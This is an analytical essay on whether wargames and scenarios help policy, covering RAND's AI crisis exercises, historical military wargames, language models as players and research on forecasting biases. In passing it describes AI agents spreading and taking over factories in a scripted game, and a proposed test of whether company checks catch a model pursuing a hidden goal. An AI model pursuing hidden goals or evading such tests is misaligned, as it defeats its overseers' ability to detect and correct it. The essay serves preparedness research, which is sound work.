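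Players in Robot Insurgency noted that AI talent is concentrated in the private sector, and some suggested partnering quickly with AI developers. The economic report recommends that governments learn to evaluate AI systems independently instead of relying on what developers tell them. A government may need both, since it could depend on a company's engineers during an emergency and still have reason to doubt the company's account of what went wrong.

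*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions that RAND Europe developed with the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian institute Mila. The sessions took place in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials in each country playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. Officials also could not reliably assess the model's risks themselves and had to rely on what the developer chose to share.

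In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model that anyone could download, with few safety constraints. Any influence the government had over FlowGPT's developer was now of little use. Structured information-sharing with one company can help in the first situation, but the second also requires stronger defences for the likely victims.

The Europeans spent part of their time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, and wanted thresholds agreed in advance. This fits what RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* calls a common finding of its research, that governments must develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it arrives. The finding is plausible, but the format almost inevitably produces it, because players with no preparation have two hours to deal with an unfamiliar emergency while a notetaker listens for missing plans. Real leaders would have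 large staffs and some existing emergency plans, although these might not suit an AI crisis.

The wish lists also omit costs. Robot Insurgency alone lists seven main capabilities and five playbooks, and players in the exercise had no budget that forced them to choose among these.

### What the games leave out

The second turn of Robot Insurgency is written in advance, so the AI agents spread and take over factories however well a group handles the first week. The exercise can therefore reveal disagreements and missing information, but not whether a group's response would have worked. Nobody plays the Chinese government, so no one can refuse the cooperation that players count on. *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a separate RAND game about relations between states.

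Some players would not be involved in handling a real crisis. Of the 50 participants in Robot Insurgency, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and other organisations. Everyone in the fourth group was a current or former official, whereas nine of the 12 people in the third were junior analysts. Smith and colleagues mostly combine the groups' answers, so readers can't tell whether experienced officials reacted differently. Because the role-play is light, players may also recommend what they think is sensible rather than what an official under political pressure would do. Serving policymakers took part in all three European sessions, which makes those sessions better evidence of how officials would act.

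With so few runs, the groups can agree partly by luck. If a concern would come up in 60% of all such groups, it has a 13% chance of coming up in all four runs of Robot Insurgency and a chance below 1% of coming up in all ten runs of Viral Uplift. More runs would not remove a bias that all the groups share. RAND chose many of its players because they already worked on AI policy or had shown an interest in it, and such people may take an AI crisis more seriously than other officials would. The team also made small changes to Robot Insurgency's scenario and options along the way, so its runs were not exact repeats.

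Girven writes that "the goal is not prediction but preparedness". That is a reasonable answer to the objection that a scenario is unlikely, since people hold fire drills in buildings that will probably never burn down. But to choose between spending limited money on disease surveillance, backup power systems or help for unemployed workers, a government needs some idea of how likely each crisis is and how much each measure would help, and the exercises provide neither.

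Smith and colleagues propose investigating the second question through future runs of Robot Insurgency in which players could identify the attacker quickly or start with better-protected infrastructure. If groups that know who attacked them still can't agree on what to do about China, faster attribution would be less useful than the first four groups believed.

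## What has wargaming done for military planning, and does the comparison with AI hold?

The Prussian army began training officers with Kriegsspiel (German for "war game") in the 1820s. The two sides wrote orders to an umpire, who moved blocks across a detailed map, worked out losses with dice and tables, and told each side only what its own troops could have seen. The rules made play slow, so in the 1870s some officers dropped most of them and let an experienced umpire decide what happened. Intelligence Rising later made the opposite change, from free play to rules.

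Other armed forces copied Kriegsspiel after Prussia's victories over Austria and France. An essay on naval wargaming from the Hoover Institution quotes Harper's Weekly, which in 1895 credited the game with the German army's efficiency in mobilising and moving troops. That overstated the game's role, since Germany also had good railways and a large professional staff. Armies that play wargames also prepare for war in many other ways, so their victories are weak evidence that the games worked.

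Peter Perla, an American wargaming specialist, argues for a "cycle of research" that combines games with mathematical analysis and with field exercises, in which real forces practise. *The Cycle of Research* (2021), a summary from the naval research centre CNA, describes how games raise questions for analysts, analysts develop theories to try out in games, and exercises show wargamers and analysts what is practical. To take an invented example, an admiral loses a fleet in a game because the ships run out of defensive missiles. Analysts calculate how many more missiles each ship would have needed. A crew at sea then finds that reloading takes twice as long as the analysts assumed, and the next game uses the slower time. In *Wargaming and The Cycle of Research and Learning* (2022), Perla also includes real operations and history in the cycle.

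### The US Naval War College between the wars

The Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, began including games in its lectures in 1886, when many American officers believed that they should learn about war at sea. By the 1920s games were its main method of teaching. Each year ended with a month-long "Big Game", usually based on War Plan Orange, the navy's plan for a war with Japan.

The historian Norman Friedman, in another essay for the Hoover Institution, explains that the games both educated officers and let the navy's leadership experiment. Both sides in the games had many aircraft, so officers who were not pilots learned what aircraft could do. William Halsey arrived as a destroyer specialist, left wanting to train in aviation, and later commanded carriers. An evaluator's comments on the 1933 Big Game led the Chief of Naval Operations to revise the Pacific war plan into the one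 the navy carried out in 1943–45. Britain's naval college, by contrast, gave its students one lecture on naval aviation and one game at the end of the course. Friedman considers the Royal Navy's record in the air undistinguished, though the two navies differed in far more than their teaching.

Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the Pacific fleet, told students in 1960 that officers had fought the war with Japan so often in Newport's game rooms that "nothing that happened during the War was a surprise". Navy Matters' *War Games* (2013) gives a fuller version of the quotation, which makes an exception for kamikaze attacks, in which Japanese pilots deliberately crashed into ships.

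The Hoover Institution essay calls this praise part of a myth. Navy leaders often dismissed the games, and their relations with the college were poor from the start because its first president after the First World War had testified against the Secretary of the Navy in Congress. According to Friedman, even after the success of 1933 the navy moved the college out of the Chief of Naval Operations' office and stopped asking for its views on warship design. The games gained most of their influence gradually, through the officers who had played them. Only graduates of the college could join the War Plans Division, which also received reports of the games.

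Nimitz's remark also sets a low standard for a forecast. People who play out a war in hundreds of different ways will probably come across most of what later happens, along with a great deal that never does. This makes a commander less likely to be surprised, but nobody could have known beforehand which games to believe. The players missed the kamikaze attacks, even though the aircraft were familiar, because they had failed to imagine what a desperate enemy would do with them.

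### Japan's game before Midway

Japan's navy rehearsed its attack on Midway, an American-held atoll in the Pacific, aboard the battleship Yamato on 1–4 May 1942. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, chief of staff to the fleet's commander, ran the game. The officer playing the Americans sent bombers from Midway's airfield against the Japanese carriers, and an umpire's dice roll gave them nine hits, enough to sink the carriers Akagi and Kaga. Ugaki reduced the hits to three, which saved Akagi. Kaga still sank, but it was back in service for a later game about the next campaign. In the real battle a month later, American aircraft destroyed both ships.

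The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battle of Midway*, for example, gives the traditional version of this story, in which the officer playing the Americans did exactly what Nimitz would do and an umpire ruled it impossible. Rob Doane, curator of the Naval War College Museum, is more sceptical in *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021). No records of the game survive, and the only witness to describe it was Mitsuo Fuchida, a pilot who wrote about it years later and was wrong about several other events. Doane also defends the ruling. In the real battle, heavy bombers from Midway dropped dozens of bombs on the carriers and hit nothing, while dive bombers from American carriers did the damage. Nine hits by land-based bombers was therefore unrealistic, and Ugaki had good reason to change the result.

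Doane is persuasive about the dice. But the roll also raised the question of what the fleet would do if it lost two carriers early on, and that question did not depend on the type of bomber. Ugaki could have corrected the number and still asked the players to answer it. Instead, if Fuchida's account is right, he repeatedly overruled the umpires, so that every operation in the plan succeeded without difficulty.

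### SIGMA and Vietnam

The US government's SIGMA wargames on Vietnam produced a warning that proved correct but had little effect. The archive entry for the Joint War Games Agency's *Sigma I-64 Final Report* describes a game held on 6–9 April 1964 with three teams of about 15 people from the government, military and intelligence agencies. One team played the US and South Vietnam, another played North Vietnam and the Viet Cong guerrillas, and the third played China. The umpires had no fixed rules for deciding results. A second game that year dropped the Chinese team, according to a Hoover Institution account of the series.

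The US was considering bombing North Vietnam to put pressure on it, but in the games this did not work. An article in War on the Rocks quotes the director's 1964 conclusion that the North could probably absorb any punishment South Vietnam was then able to deliver by air and commando raids, and still keep up its pressure on the South. The report on the April game added that the strategy would need strong support from Congress and the public.

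The US began sustained bombing a few months after the second game. At a Hoover Institution event, the historian and former national security adviser H. R. McMaster said the administration had ignored the games' conclusions and called this period the setup for some very bad decisions. Kempster (1985), in *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*, suggested that the US might have avoided the tragedy.

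This is easy to say in hindsight. The umpires used their own judgment to decide what bombing would achieve, so the finding was their expert opinion, and an official who believed in bombing could reply that they had assumed their conclusion. In 1966, well after the escalation, the players and umpires were still arguing about whether bombing could bring North Vietnam to negotiate. More games would not have settled this, but analysts could have worked out what supplies the war in the South required and how much of them bombing could stop. Perla's cycle calls for this kind of follow-up.

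### Millennium Challenge 2002

Millennium Challenge was a $250 million American exercise that combined computer simulations with live forces. Its scenario was set in 2007. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the opposing "Red" side. According to the National Security Archive (2024), Red attacked from commercial ships and by other unconventional means, and defeated the simulated American ("Blue") battle group in ten minutes.

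The controllers then brought most of the fleet back. Van Riper's report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), became public in 2024, eleven years after a researcher requested it. According to the report, a retired naval officer with 30 years of experience judged from the simulation that Blue had lost major warships and amphibious ships, which carry landing forces. The controllers ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of either type. They reached that ruling by working backwards from the ships Blue needed to continue the exercise.

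Other rulings restricted Red. It could not begin major attacks at night, because Blue had too few staff to operate around the clock. The controllers refused to let Red have terrorists shoot down a transport plane, because the computer handling Blue's deployment could not be interrupted. From 29 July the exercise director gave orders to Red's forces directly, so Blue no longer faced an independent opponent. Blue fired 67 more of one new defensive missile than the navy would have owned in 2007, even if the first 50 had arrived a year early. Van Riper warned against drawing any conclusions from the success of Blue's missile defences.

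The organisers had live troops on a schedule, and sending everybody home after the first battle would have been wasteful. Restarting a game after an early defeat is reasonable if somebody records and studies the defeat. The deeper problem was the exercise's official purpose, which was to both "demonstrate and assess" a new way of fighting. These aims conflict because an assessment has to allow for failure, which would be embarrassing in a demonstration.

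Van Riper was not neutral, and called his own evaluations subjective. The simulation also favoured Red at first, because some of Blue's defensive missiles could not shoot down missiles launched from aircraft. But Blue's early defeat did not depend on this error, since only one more Blue ship survived when the retired officer removed every hit by air-launched missiles. *Six Rules for Wargaming* (Anderson and Dilegge, 2015) reports that teachers have used Millennium Challenge for over a decade as an example of how not to run a wargame, and that the command responsible for it never recovered its credibility.

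### Twenty-four invasions of Taiwan

*The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) describes a more recent game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026, which the Washington think tank CSIS ran 24 times. The designers fixed the rules before play began so that no umpire could rescue a favoured plan. They based some rules on weapons data and others on history. For example, they estimated how fast China could land troops by studying the landings in Normandy, Okinawa and the Falklands.

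For example, under the rule for missile attacks on ships, a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 70% chance of hitting. The chance that at least one hits is therefore 1 − 0.3² = 91%. The designers also allowed for electronic defences, malfunctions and serious mistakes by either side. On average, 7.4% of supersonic missiles reached their targets.

The designers suspected this hit rate was too low. In real attacks since 1967 on ships that were alert and defending themselves, 34 of 124 missiles had hit, or 27%. So they tried a 25% hit rate in some runs, and varied other assumptions in the same way.

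| Scenario | Main assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base (3 runs) | The most likely value for everything | Two Chinese defeats and one stalemate going against China |
| Pessimistic (most of the runs) | A common American missile cannot hit ships; often also late American entry or weaker Taiwanese forces | A few Chinese defeats, mostly stalemates, no clear Chinese victory |
| Optimistic (2 runs) | Several advantages for the defenders, such as more airfields in Japan | Two quick Chinese defeats |
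| Taiwan alone (1 run) | The US and Japan stay out | China takes the island in ten weeks |
| "Ragnarok" (1 run) | Japan stays neutral and China can keep American bombers away | China wins |

The report gives the number of pessimistic runs as 19 in one place and 18 in another, and either figure would bring the total above 24. It is therefore unwise to calculate precise success rates from the results, but it is clear that China won only when the US stayed out or could not use its bases in Japan.

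Some of the details are more useful to a planner than who won. In every run of the base scenario, the US lost two aircraft carriers and between 168 and 372 aircraft. About 90% of the aircraft the defenders lost were destroyed on the ground, so in the optimistic runs better American pilots made little difference, but spreading aircraft over more airports reduced losses. Engineers can check this conclusion by calculating how many missiles it takes to destroy aircraft in shelters or at scattered airfields.

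The games also showed that the most important unknown was whether a US missile built to attack targets on land could also hit moving ships. The US was due to have about 3,650 of these missiles, and about 450 of a related long-range type built to attack ships. If the land-attack missiles can hit moving ships, the US can destroy the invasion fleet quickly from a safe distance; otherwise the war goes much worse for the defenders. The navy can investigate this at a test range without running another game.

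Cancian and colleagues say that their game is "not predictive". They do not estimate the probability that China will invade, and their players played military commanders who could not make political or nuclear decisions. One of the designers explains in MIT Security Studies Program's *Why We Believe the U.S. Still Has the Upper Hand in War* that they varied the weapons' performance because there has been no large modern air and naval war to provide data. The armed forces have more resources for this work. The Pentagon's games use classified information about weapons, and Military Times' *In think tank's Taiwan war game, US beats China at high cost* reports that the Marine Corps simulates some scenarios hundreds or even thousands of times.

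### Finding surprises and testing predictions

The economist Thomas Schelling, who ran crisis games for American officials in the early 1960s, made the best-known case for them. He argued that nobody, however rigorous or imaginative, can list the things that would never occur to them. An opponent can think of some of these things, because the opponent has different aims and is trying to win.

Such a surprise is equally useful whether or not the rest of the game is realistic. After Van Riper attacked from commercial ships, the navy could ask how its crews would recognise that threat. Similarly, one group in RAND's Robot Insurgency raised the danger of an AI controlling the telephone networks, and any government can plan for that.

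Repeating a wargame with different teams makes it more likely to reveal a surprise. If 5% of teams would think of a certain attack, one game has a 5% chance of revealing it, and 24 games have a 71% chance (1 − 0.95²⁴). This calculation assumes that the teams think independently, but officers who attended the same courses will tend to miss the same things.

A game cannot confirm a prediction in the same way. A game designer writing in War on the Rocks notes that games cannot credibly predict how a new weapon will perform. Designers set the weapon's performance in the rules, so it cannot also be a result. The players' decisions are results, but they usually come from very few runs. China won none of the three base runs in the CSIS game. If its chance of winning each run had been 30%, it would still have lost or drawn all three about a third of the time. Adding the other 21 runs doesn't solve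 this, because they used different assumptions.

Wargamers disagree about how much a game can establish. Jon Compton, a proponent of analytic games, wants a small group to play an evidence-based game many times to answer a defined question, and wants wargamers to take charge of the whole analysis. Perla and several colleagues replied in War on the Rocks that games do need to be combined with analysis and exercises, but that wargamers should not have the central role in combining them. Ed McGrady thinks games work best as a way of telling stories. Cancian and colleagues think problems arise when people design a game for one purpose and use it for another. For example, a game that taught its players a great deal may be useless as evidence about the world.

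### Language models as players

People are expensive to gather, and the same experts are rarely free for 24 days of play, but language models could take their places. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that works with American intelligence agencies, built and then tested with the CIA. In Snow Globe, models can advise human players, act as allies or enemies, decide what happens next, or play a whole game repeatedly without people. Most earlier automated games restricted players to a fixed list of moves, but a language model can respond to any move a player can put into words.

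In April 2025 six people used Snow Globe to respond to an invented international crisis. They chose assistants with different temperaments, including a Pacifist that preferred the least aggressive option and an Aggressor that preferred the most aggressive. Three-quarters of those surveyed said their assistant had suggested a course of action they had not considered. This is encouraging for Schelling's purpose, but probably only four people answered, since three-quarters of six is not a whole number. All the respondents also agreed that their assistant "seemed accurate", which measures their trust in it rather than its accuracy.

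Brennan and colleagues found that one small model often leaned towards negotiation even when its assigned character should have preferred something else. A thousand automated games with that model would look reassuringly peaceful because of this tendency, not because of anything in world politics. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that real officials would escalate a crisis 20% of the time and a model playing them does so 35% of the time. A thousand runs would put the model's rate at 35%, give or take three percentage points, but would not bring the estimate any closer to the officials' 20%.

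Comparisons with people are therefore essential. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared how national security experts and language models simulating such experts responded to a fictional crisis between the US and China. Their choices were similar overall but differed significantly on particular actions. Today's models are much more capable, but they may not be better at imitating a tired minister under political pressure, and a model that made better decisions than the minister would be a poor stand-in too.

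Models seem most useful when they don't need to resemble a real person. They can play a new game hundreds of times to find loopholes in the rules before people play it, or search for moves that a human team has missed. Brennan and colleagues consider a model's tendency to make things up a benefit, because an invented crisis needs plausible invented details. That is true of a fictional minister's speech, but the tendency is a drawback when the model acts as umpire, because a plausible account of a successful cyberattack is no evidence that the attack would succeed.

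In wargames about AI, models could also play the AI. They are real AI systems, whereas a person in that role has to guess how one would behave. But a current model can't show what a much more capable successor would do, and its behaviour may depend heavily on how the organisers describe the role. Automated play also can't replace whatever officials gain from taking part themselves.

### How AI games compare

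CSIS's designers knew the width of the Taiwan Strait, could count each side's ships and had test results for many of the weapons. The corresponding facts in an AI game are how quickly AI improves, whether it shares its developers' goals, and how good it is at hacking or persuasion, and designers have to assume most of them. In the AI Futures Project's exercise, dice determine the AI's values, and the odds aren't based on test results. Measurements of existing systems, such as METR's time horizons, help describe a game's starting point, but the outcome usually depends on systems that nobody has built.

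The difference in opponents is smaller. Military games can draw on professional officers who have spent years studying an enemy's forces, and Van Riper showed what an experienced opponent can do. But American military games rely mostly on Americans to play China, a weakness they share with Intelligence Rising. The greater problem for AI games is that no player has ever been, or fought, a superintelligence.

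AI games are no longer behind in the number of runs, but CSIS's 24 runs are better evidence about causes because the designers kept the same rules throughout and deliberately varied specific assumptions. The rules of Intelligence Rising changed over the years, and the two versions of the AI Futures Project's exercise that Thomas Kwa played probably differed in more ways than which government was cautious.

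AI wargaming differs most from military wargaming in its lack of field exercises. Between the wars, the US Navy took its carriers to sea each year for large mock battles, which could expose errors in the rules of the Newport games. No one can hold an exercise with a superintelligence, but parts of an AI game can be tested now. Researchers could train a present-day model to pursue a hidden goal subtly and see whether a company's real tests detect it. The tests in Kwa's second game failed to do so. Governments could practise isolating a data centre, or see how many hidden chips a team of inspectors finds. The results could replace some of the assumptions in the next game.

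Military institutions have a mixed record of acting on what they learn from wargames. The 1933 Big Game changed a war plan, but the SIGMA games did not change policy, even though their players came from the government. The interwar navy had an advantage because its planners had played the games and continued to receive reports on them. AI policy has no equally established place to send results, and officials who spend two hours in an exercise may have changed jobs before the crisis comes.

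### Weapons that nobody had used

Defenders of AI games can reply that military games have often dealt with weapons that had never been used in war. Students at Newport played out carrier battles before any carrier fleets had fought each other. Cold War games dealt with nuclear wars that have never happened. Even the CSIS game had no combat data on how a modern Chinese anti-ship missile would perform against an American destroyer.

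Test data can also be badly wrong. Cancian and colleagues point out that before the Vietnam War, tests suggested that two American air-to-air missiles would hit their targets 71% and 65% of the time, but in combat the rates were 9% and 15%. The air force's F-4 fighter had no built-in gun because its designers had trusted the tests. A wargame using the same figures would have overstated one missile's hit rate almost eightfold.

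This reply refutes the claim that a game is worthless unless its technology has been used in war, but AI games still rest on less established knowledge than most military ones. Newport's players were unsure how carriers would fight, but they knew roughly how far and how fast aircraft could fly, and they based hit probabilities on real tests with bombers and ships' guns. Even a large error in a game's hit rate for a missile doesn't affect its figures for the missile's range or the number in stock. In an AI game, the designers may be wrong about whether the decisive technology arrives within months or decades. The technology may also have aims of its own, unlike an aircraft or a missile.

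Nuclear crisis games are a closer comparison. Tests had shown what the bombs could do, but nobody knew how leaders would behave in a nuclear war, and there has been no such war to learn from. Officials could use the games to find out what they had failed to prepare for, but not to predict how a nuclear war would go. AI games deserve about as much trust, though there is even more doubt about the technology.

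AI wargames have one advantage over nuclear games, which is that weaker versions of the technology are already in daily use. Designers can compare their rules with new measurements every few months, as CSIS's designers compared their 7.4% with the 27% seen in combat. Like CSIS, they could also replay the same game under different assumptions, with AI that improves slowly or quickly and AI that is poor or superb at persuasion. If company teams refused to delay a risky system in every version, that result would not depend on a single guess about AI.

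## Do scenarios and games improve people's judgement?

A scenario becomes less likely with every step its writers add, so a long one is likely to come true only if each step is nearly certain.

| Chance of each step, given the earlier ones | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |

The probability of each event in a scenario depends on the events before it. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that Chinese spies have a 30% chance of stealing an American AI model in general, but an 80% chance if China has fallen behind and cannot catch up by itself. If the story has already put China in that position, 80% is the right figure. A critic who multiplied ten standalone chances of 30% would get 0.0006% and greatly underestimate the story's probability.

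Readers tend to mistake a more detailed story for a more likely one, because details make it easier to picture. *AI 2027* has many such details, including named companies and a month-by-month plot.

### An invasion of Poland

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance of a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the US and the Soviet Union in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and that suspension. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports average estimates of 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

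An invasion and a break together cannot be more likely than a break alone, because every future with both is also a future with a break. Judging the combination to be more likely is called the conjunction fallacy. The forecasters made the same mistake when they judged the likelihood of a fall in oil consumption, as did 245 students when they judged the likelihood of a flood.

| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Outcome alone | Outcome and cause |
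|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| American oil consumption falls 30% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |

Tversky and Kahneman think people start by estimating how likely a break in relations would be after an invasion. A break seems quite likely in that case, and people don't lower their estimate enough to allow for how unlikely the invasion is. If an invasion had a 1% chance and a break would follow 40% of the time, the chance of both would be 0.4%, but people would start from 40%.

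Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They asked 115 students whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55, and 58% wrongly chose the second. When the question combined one man's heart attack with the age of a different, unrelated man, the error rate fell to 29%. The link between age and heart attacks had made the longer description more convincing, and scenario writers spend much of their time adding such links.

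The Istanbul result is weakened by the fact that no forecaster saw both versions. Someone who had never thought of Poland might have learned from the question that relations could collapse in one more way, and sensibly raised the estimate. In that case, the scenario helped, and the group that saw only the outcome made the mistake. This could explain part of the difference, but not the heart attack result, since those students saw both descriptions side by side.

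The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objects that such errors can disappear when people are asked about frequencies instead of probabilities, as Collins explains in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Tversky and Kahneman also made the error rarer by rewording the heart attack question, though asking for percentages was not enough. Readers of a scenario can ask themselves in how many of 100 imagined futures the US nationalises an AI company, and in how many of those China steals a model first. Someone who answers 20 to the first question is unlikely to answer 30 to the second.

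Stories also make plans seem more likely to succeed than they are. The likely steps that lead to success are easy to picture, while the many ways a plan can fail each seem unlikely. If a plan needs ten safeguards and each has a 95% chance of holding, there is a 40% chance that at least one fails. A story in which the plan works can make this risk hard to notice, especially in prescriptive scenarios such as Plan A.

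### Tetlock's experts and the breakup of Canada

Scenario consultants say their exercises reduce overconfidence by making clients imagine how they could be wrong. The political psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this for his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Experts imagined various ways Canada might break up and various futures for the Japanese economy, and estimated the probabilities.

Before the exercise, each expert's probabilities added up to about 100%, as they must when exactly one of the outcomes will happen. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158%, according to economist Bryan Caplan's account for Econlib (2006). Almost every outcome seemed more likely to the experts once they had pictured it. They also raised their probabilities for events that did not happen, which made their forecasts less accurate.

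Tetlock divides experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory, and "foxes", who combine many ideas and doubt their own conclusions. Foxes are generally the better forecasters, but the scenario exercise harmed their forecasts most, especially when they specialised in the subject. Hedgehogs were harmed less because they had dismissed the odder possibilities. LeCompte, in a review of *Expert Political Judgment*, adds that the effect was larger for scenarios in which things changed than for those in which they stayed the same, and grew with the amount of detail.

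It is easy to fix the total but harder to fix the forecast. In this invented example, an expert considers four outcomes for Canada.

| Outcome | Before the exercise | After it | After rescaling to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada stays united | 80% | 70% | 44% |
| Only Quebec leaves | 10% | 35% | 22% |
| Quebec leaves and the rest splits up | 6% | 30% | 19% |
| Another province leaves first | 4% | 23% | 15% |
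| Total | 100% | 158% | 100% |

The rescaled column is consistent, but the chance that Canada stays united has fallen from 80% to 44% without any new evidence about Canada. When Tetlock pointed out the inconsistency, foxes tended to correct their numbers towards the scenarios, as the rescaling does. Hedgehogs tended to return to their original forecasts, which was the better choice in this case.

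Tetlock's remedy was for experts to keep imagining alternatives while consciously checking how they are thinking, so that they neither force every event into a theory nor are swayed by every plausible story. For example, a forecaster could write down probabilities before reading a scenario and then ask what evidence, apart from the story's vividness, justifies each change to them.

The evidence that scenarios reduce accuracy is limited. Canada stayed together, so any exercise that made people take a breakup more seriously would have worsened their scores. The same exercise might have helped experts on the Soviet Union in 1988. It might also have helped many AI forecasters in 2025, since most of them expected too little progress over the following 18 months. The probabilities that added up to more than 100% are stronger evidence, because they are wrong whatever happens.

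Scenario exercises did reduce hindsight bias, the tendency to remember one's forecasts as more accurate than they were. When experts thought through how things had looked at the time, they remembered their predictions more accurately, though still with some bias. But when they imagined alternative histories in detail, their probabilities again added up to far more than 100%.

### Acting out a dispute

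Tetlock's experts imagined the future alone. Role-play, which adds other people with different aims, has a better record. In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), Kesten Green compared three ways of predicting how real conflicts had ended. The six conflicts included a nurses' pay dispute, a row between American football players and team owners over revenue, and an investment decision at British Steel. Green or earlier researchers disguised some of the conflicts so that participants would not recognise them.

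Some participants read a description and picked the most likely decision from a list. Game theorists, who analyse conflicts mathematically, received the same material by email. The role-players read about their own role, then about the conflict, and then acted it out. In the nurses' dispute, two people played managers, two played union negotiators and one played a mediator. They could hold private talks as well as formal meetings, usually for 45 minutes to an hour, and whatever they agreed on became the forecast.

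| Method | People | Forecasts | Correct, averaged over the six conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | – | – | 27% |
| Unaided judgement | 290 | 207 | 28% |
| Game theorists | 21 | 99 | 37% |
| Role-play | 933 | 158 | 64% |

The game theorists' small lead over unaided judgement came almost entirely from one conflict, about a drug company's board, in which the opposing side was absent. In the other five, according to *Role Play Works*, the game theorists were right 28% of the time and the unaided students 27%. Green's *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (2004) made a larger comparison across eight conflicts, five of them used before. Role-play was right in 62% of 105 forecasts, against 31% of 102 for game theorists and 32% of 357 for students using unaided judgement.

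Most of the unaided forecasters in these comparisons were students, but Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, found that expertise made no apparent difference to accuracy. Experts had expected it to. Without a formal method, they were right only about a third of the time, while forecasters who systematically compared a conflict with similar past ones were right 45% of the time.

According to Green, students acting as nurses do better than experts thinking about nurses because role-play is more realistic. It includes some of the emotion and complexity of a negotiation, whereas game theorists have to simplify it. Each player also has to respond to what the others actually do, including things a single analyst would not have expected.

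The 158 role-play forecasts are repeated answers to questions about six conflicts, which is a small number to generalise from. Some of these conflicts also had surprising endings, which makes ordinary judgement look bad. On three of the older ones, unaided judges were right only 13% of the time in earlier research and 19% in Green's, which is worse than guessing. For the two conflicts Green added, the published averages imply that unaided judges were right about half the time. Role-players were right 59% of the time on one and 82% on the other, so they still did better, but by less.

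The game theorists were also an unusual group. Green wrote to 558 addresses, and only 21 people sent forecasts. Most who gave a reason for refusing were too busy, but eight said their speciality didn't apply, and six thought game theory was the wrong tool for these problems. This makes the study a poor test of game theory at its best. But participants could skip conflicts they found difficult, which probably raised their score. A commentary, *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment*, argues that the design favoured game theory and that role-play's real advantage may be larger. Its author, J. Scott Armstrong, had worked with Green and first used four of the six conflicts, so his opinion is not independent.

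A good forecast also doesn't help if nobody believes it. In the late 1990s, executives at the New Zealand company Contact Energy played the managers of rival electricity generators to see how a new market would work. The executives ignored the result because the players' behaviour was so different from what they had expected. A manager later told Green that the exercise had "already foretold the future", which the company discovered "to our cost". This is one manager's recollection, but it resembles what happened to the SIGMA games on Vietnam.

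Green's results suggest that role-play could help predict whether a company would accept a particular government offer, if the parties and their options are clear. They don't suggest that a game can predict when AI will automate research or whether it will be misaligned, because designers or facilitators decide those things in the game. Green's players also chose from a list that included the real decision, and an average of about 26 groups played each conflict. An AI game usually has no such list and covers months or years, and each early decision changes the later ones. Even with Green's simpler conflicts, a single role-play was wrong more than a third of the time.

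### Controlled studies of scenario planning

Companies have used scenarios since the 1960s, but researchers have rarely tested them. *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*, an article in MIT Sloan Management Review, calls evidence of their effect on executives' judgement "almost nonexistent" and adds that the few experiments have had conflicting results.

*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports three field experiments with people who worked on long-range investment decisions. The subject was transport infrastructure, which can take years to build and lasts for decades. Two to six days before a workshop, each participant judged whether to invest in various projects, without having seen any of the four scenarios. The researchers could then compare these judgements with those participants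 made after using a scenario. This was more than a classroom exercise, because the organisations taking part planned to use the results.

Some earlier studies had found that using several scenarios made people more confident, and others that it made them less confident. Phadnis and colleagues found no overall change in either direction. People liked a project more if it was useful in the scenario they had worked with, and less if it was not.

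Scenarios can change professional advice without improving it. Suppose planners show one group a scenario with booming trade and another a scenario with high tariffs, then ask both about enlarging a port. The first group will probably become keener on the project and the second less keen, and at most one of them will have moved closer to the truth. Whoever chooses the scenarios therefore has a good deal of influence over the advice.

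According to Collins's *Better forecasting*, the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament that Tetlock helped to lead, trained participants in either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development for less than an hour a year. Collins counts the programme as a rare case in which teaching people about their biases improved their judgement. The scenario lessons covered assumptions, driving forces, and best and worst cases, but also taught that the probabilities of all outcomes must add up to 100%, a rule that Tetlock's experts on Canada had broken. Any benefit from these lessons could therefore come from learning that rule as much as from developing scenarios.

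More evidence may come from Britain. In *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023) argue for testing foresight methods experimentally. They had by then run three controlled experiments related to scenario planning, but the results were still under review.

Wargame designers also make controlled comparisons, but often to answer other questions. Neither CSIS's Taiwan games nor Lamparth's comparison of experts with language models shows whether playing improved anyone's judgement about the future.

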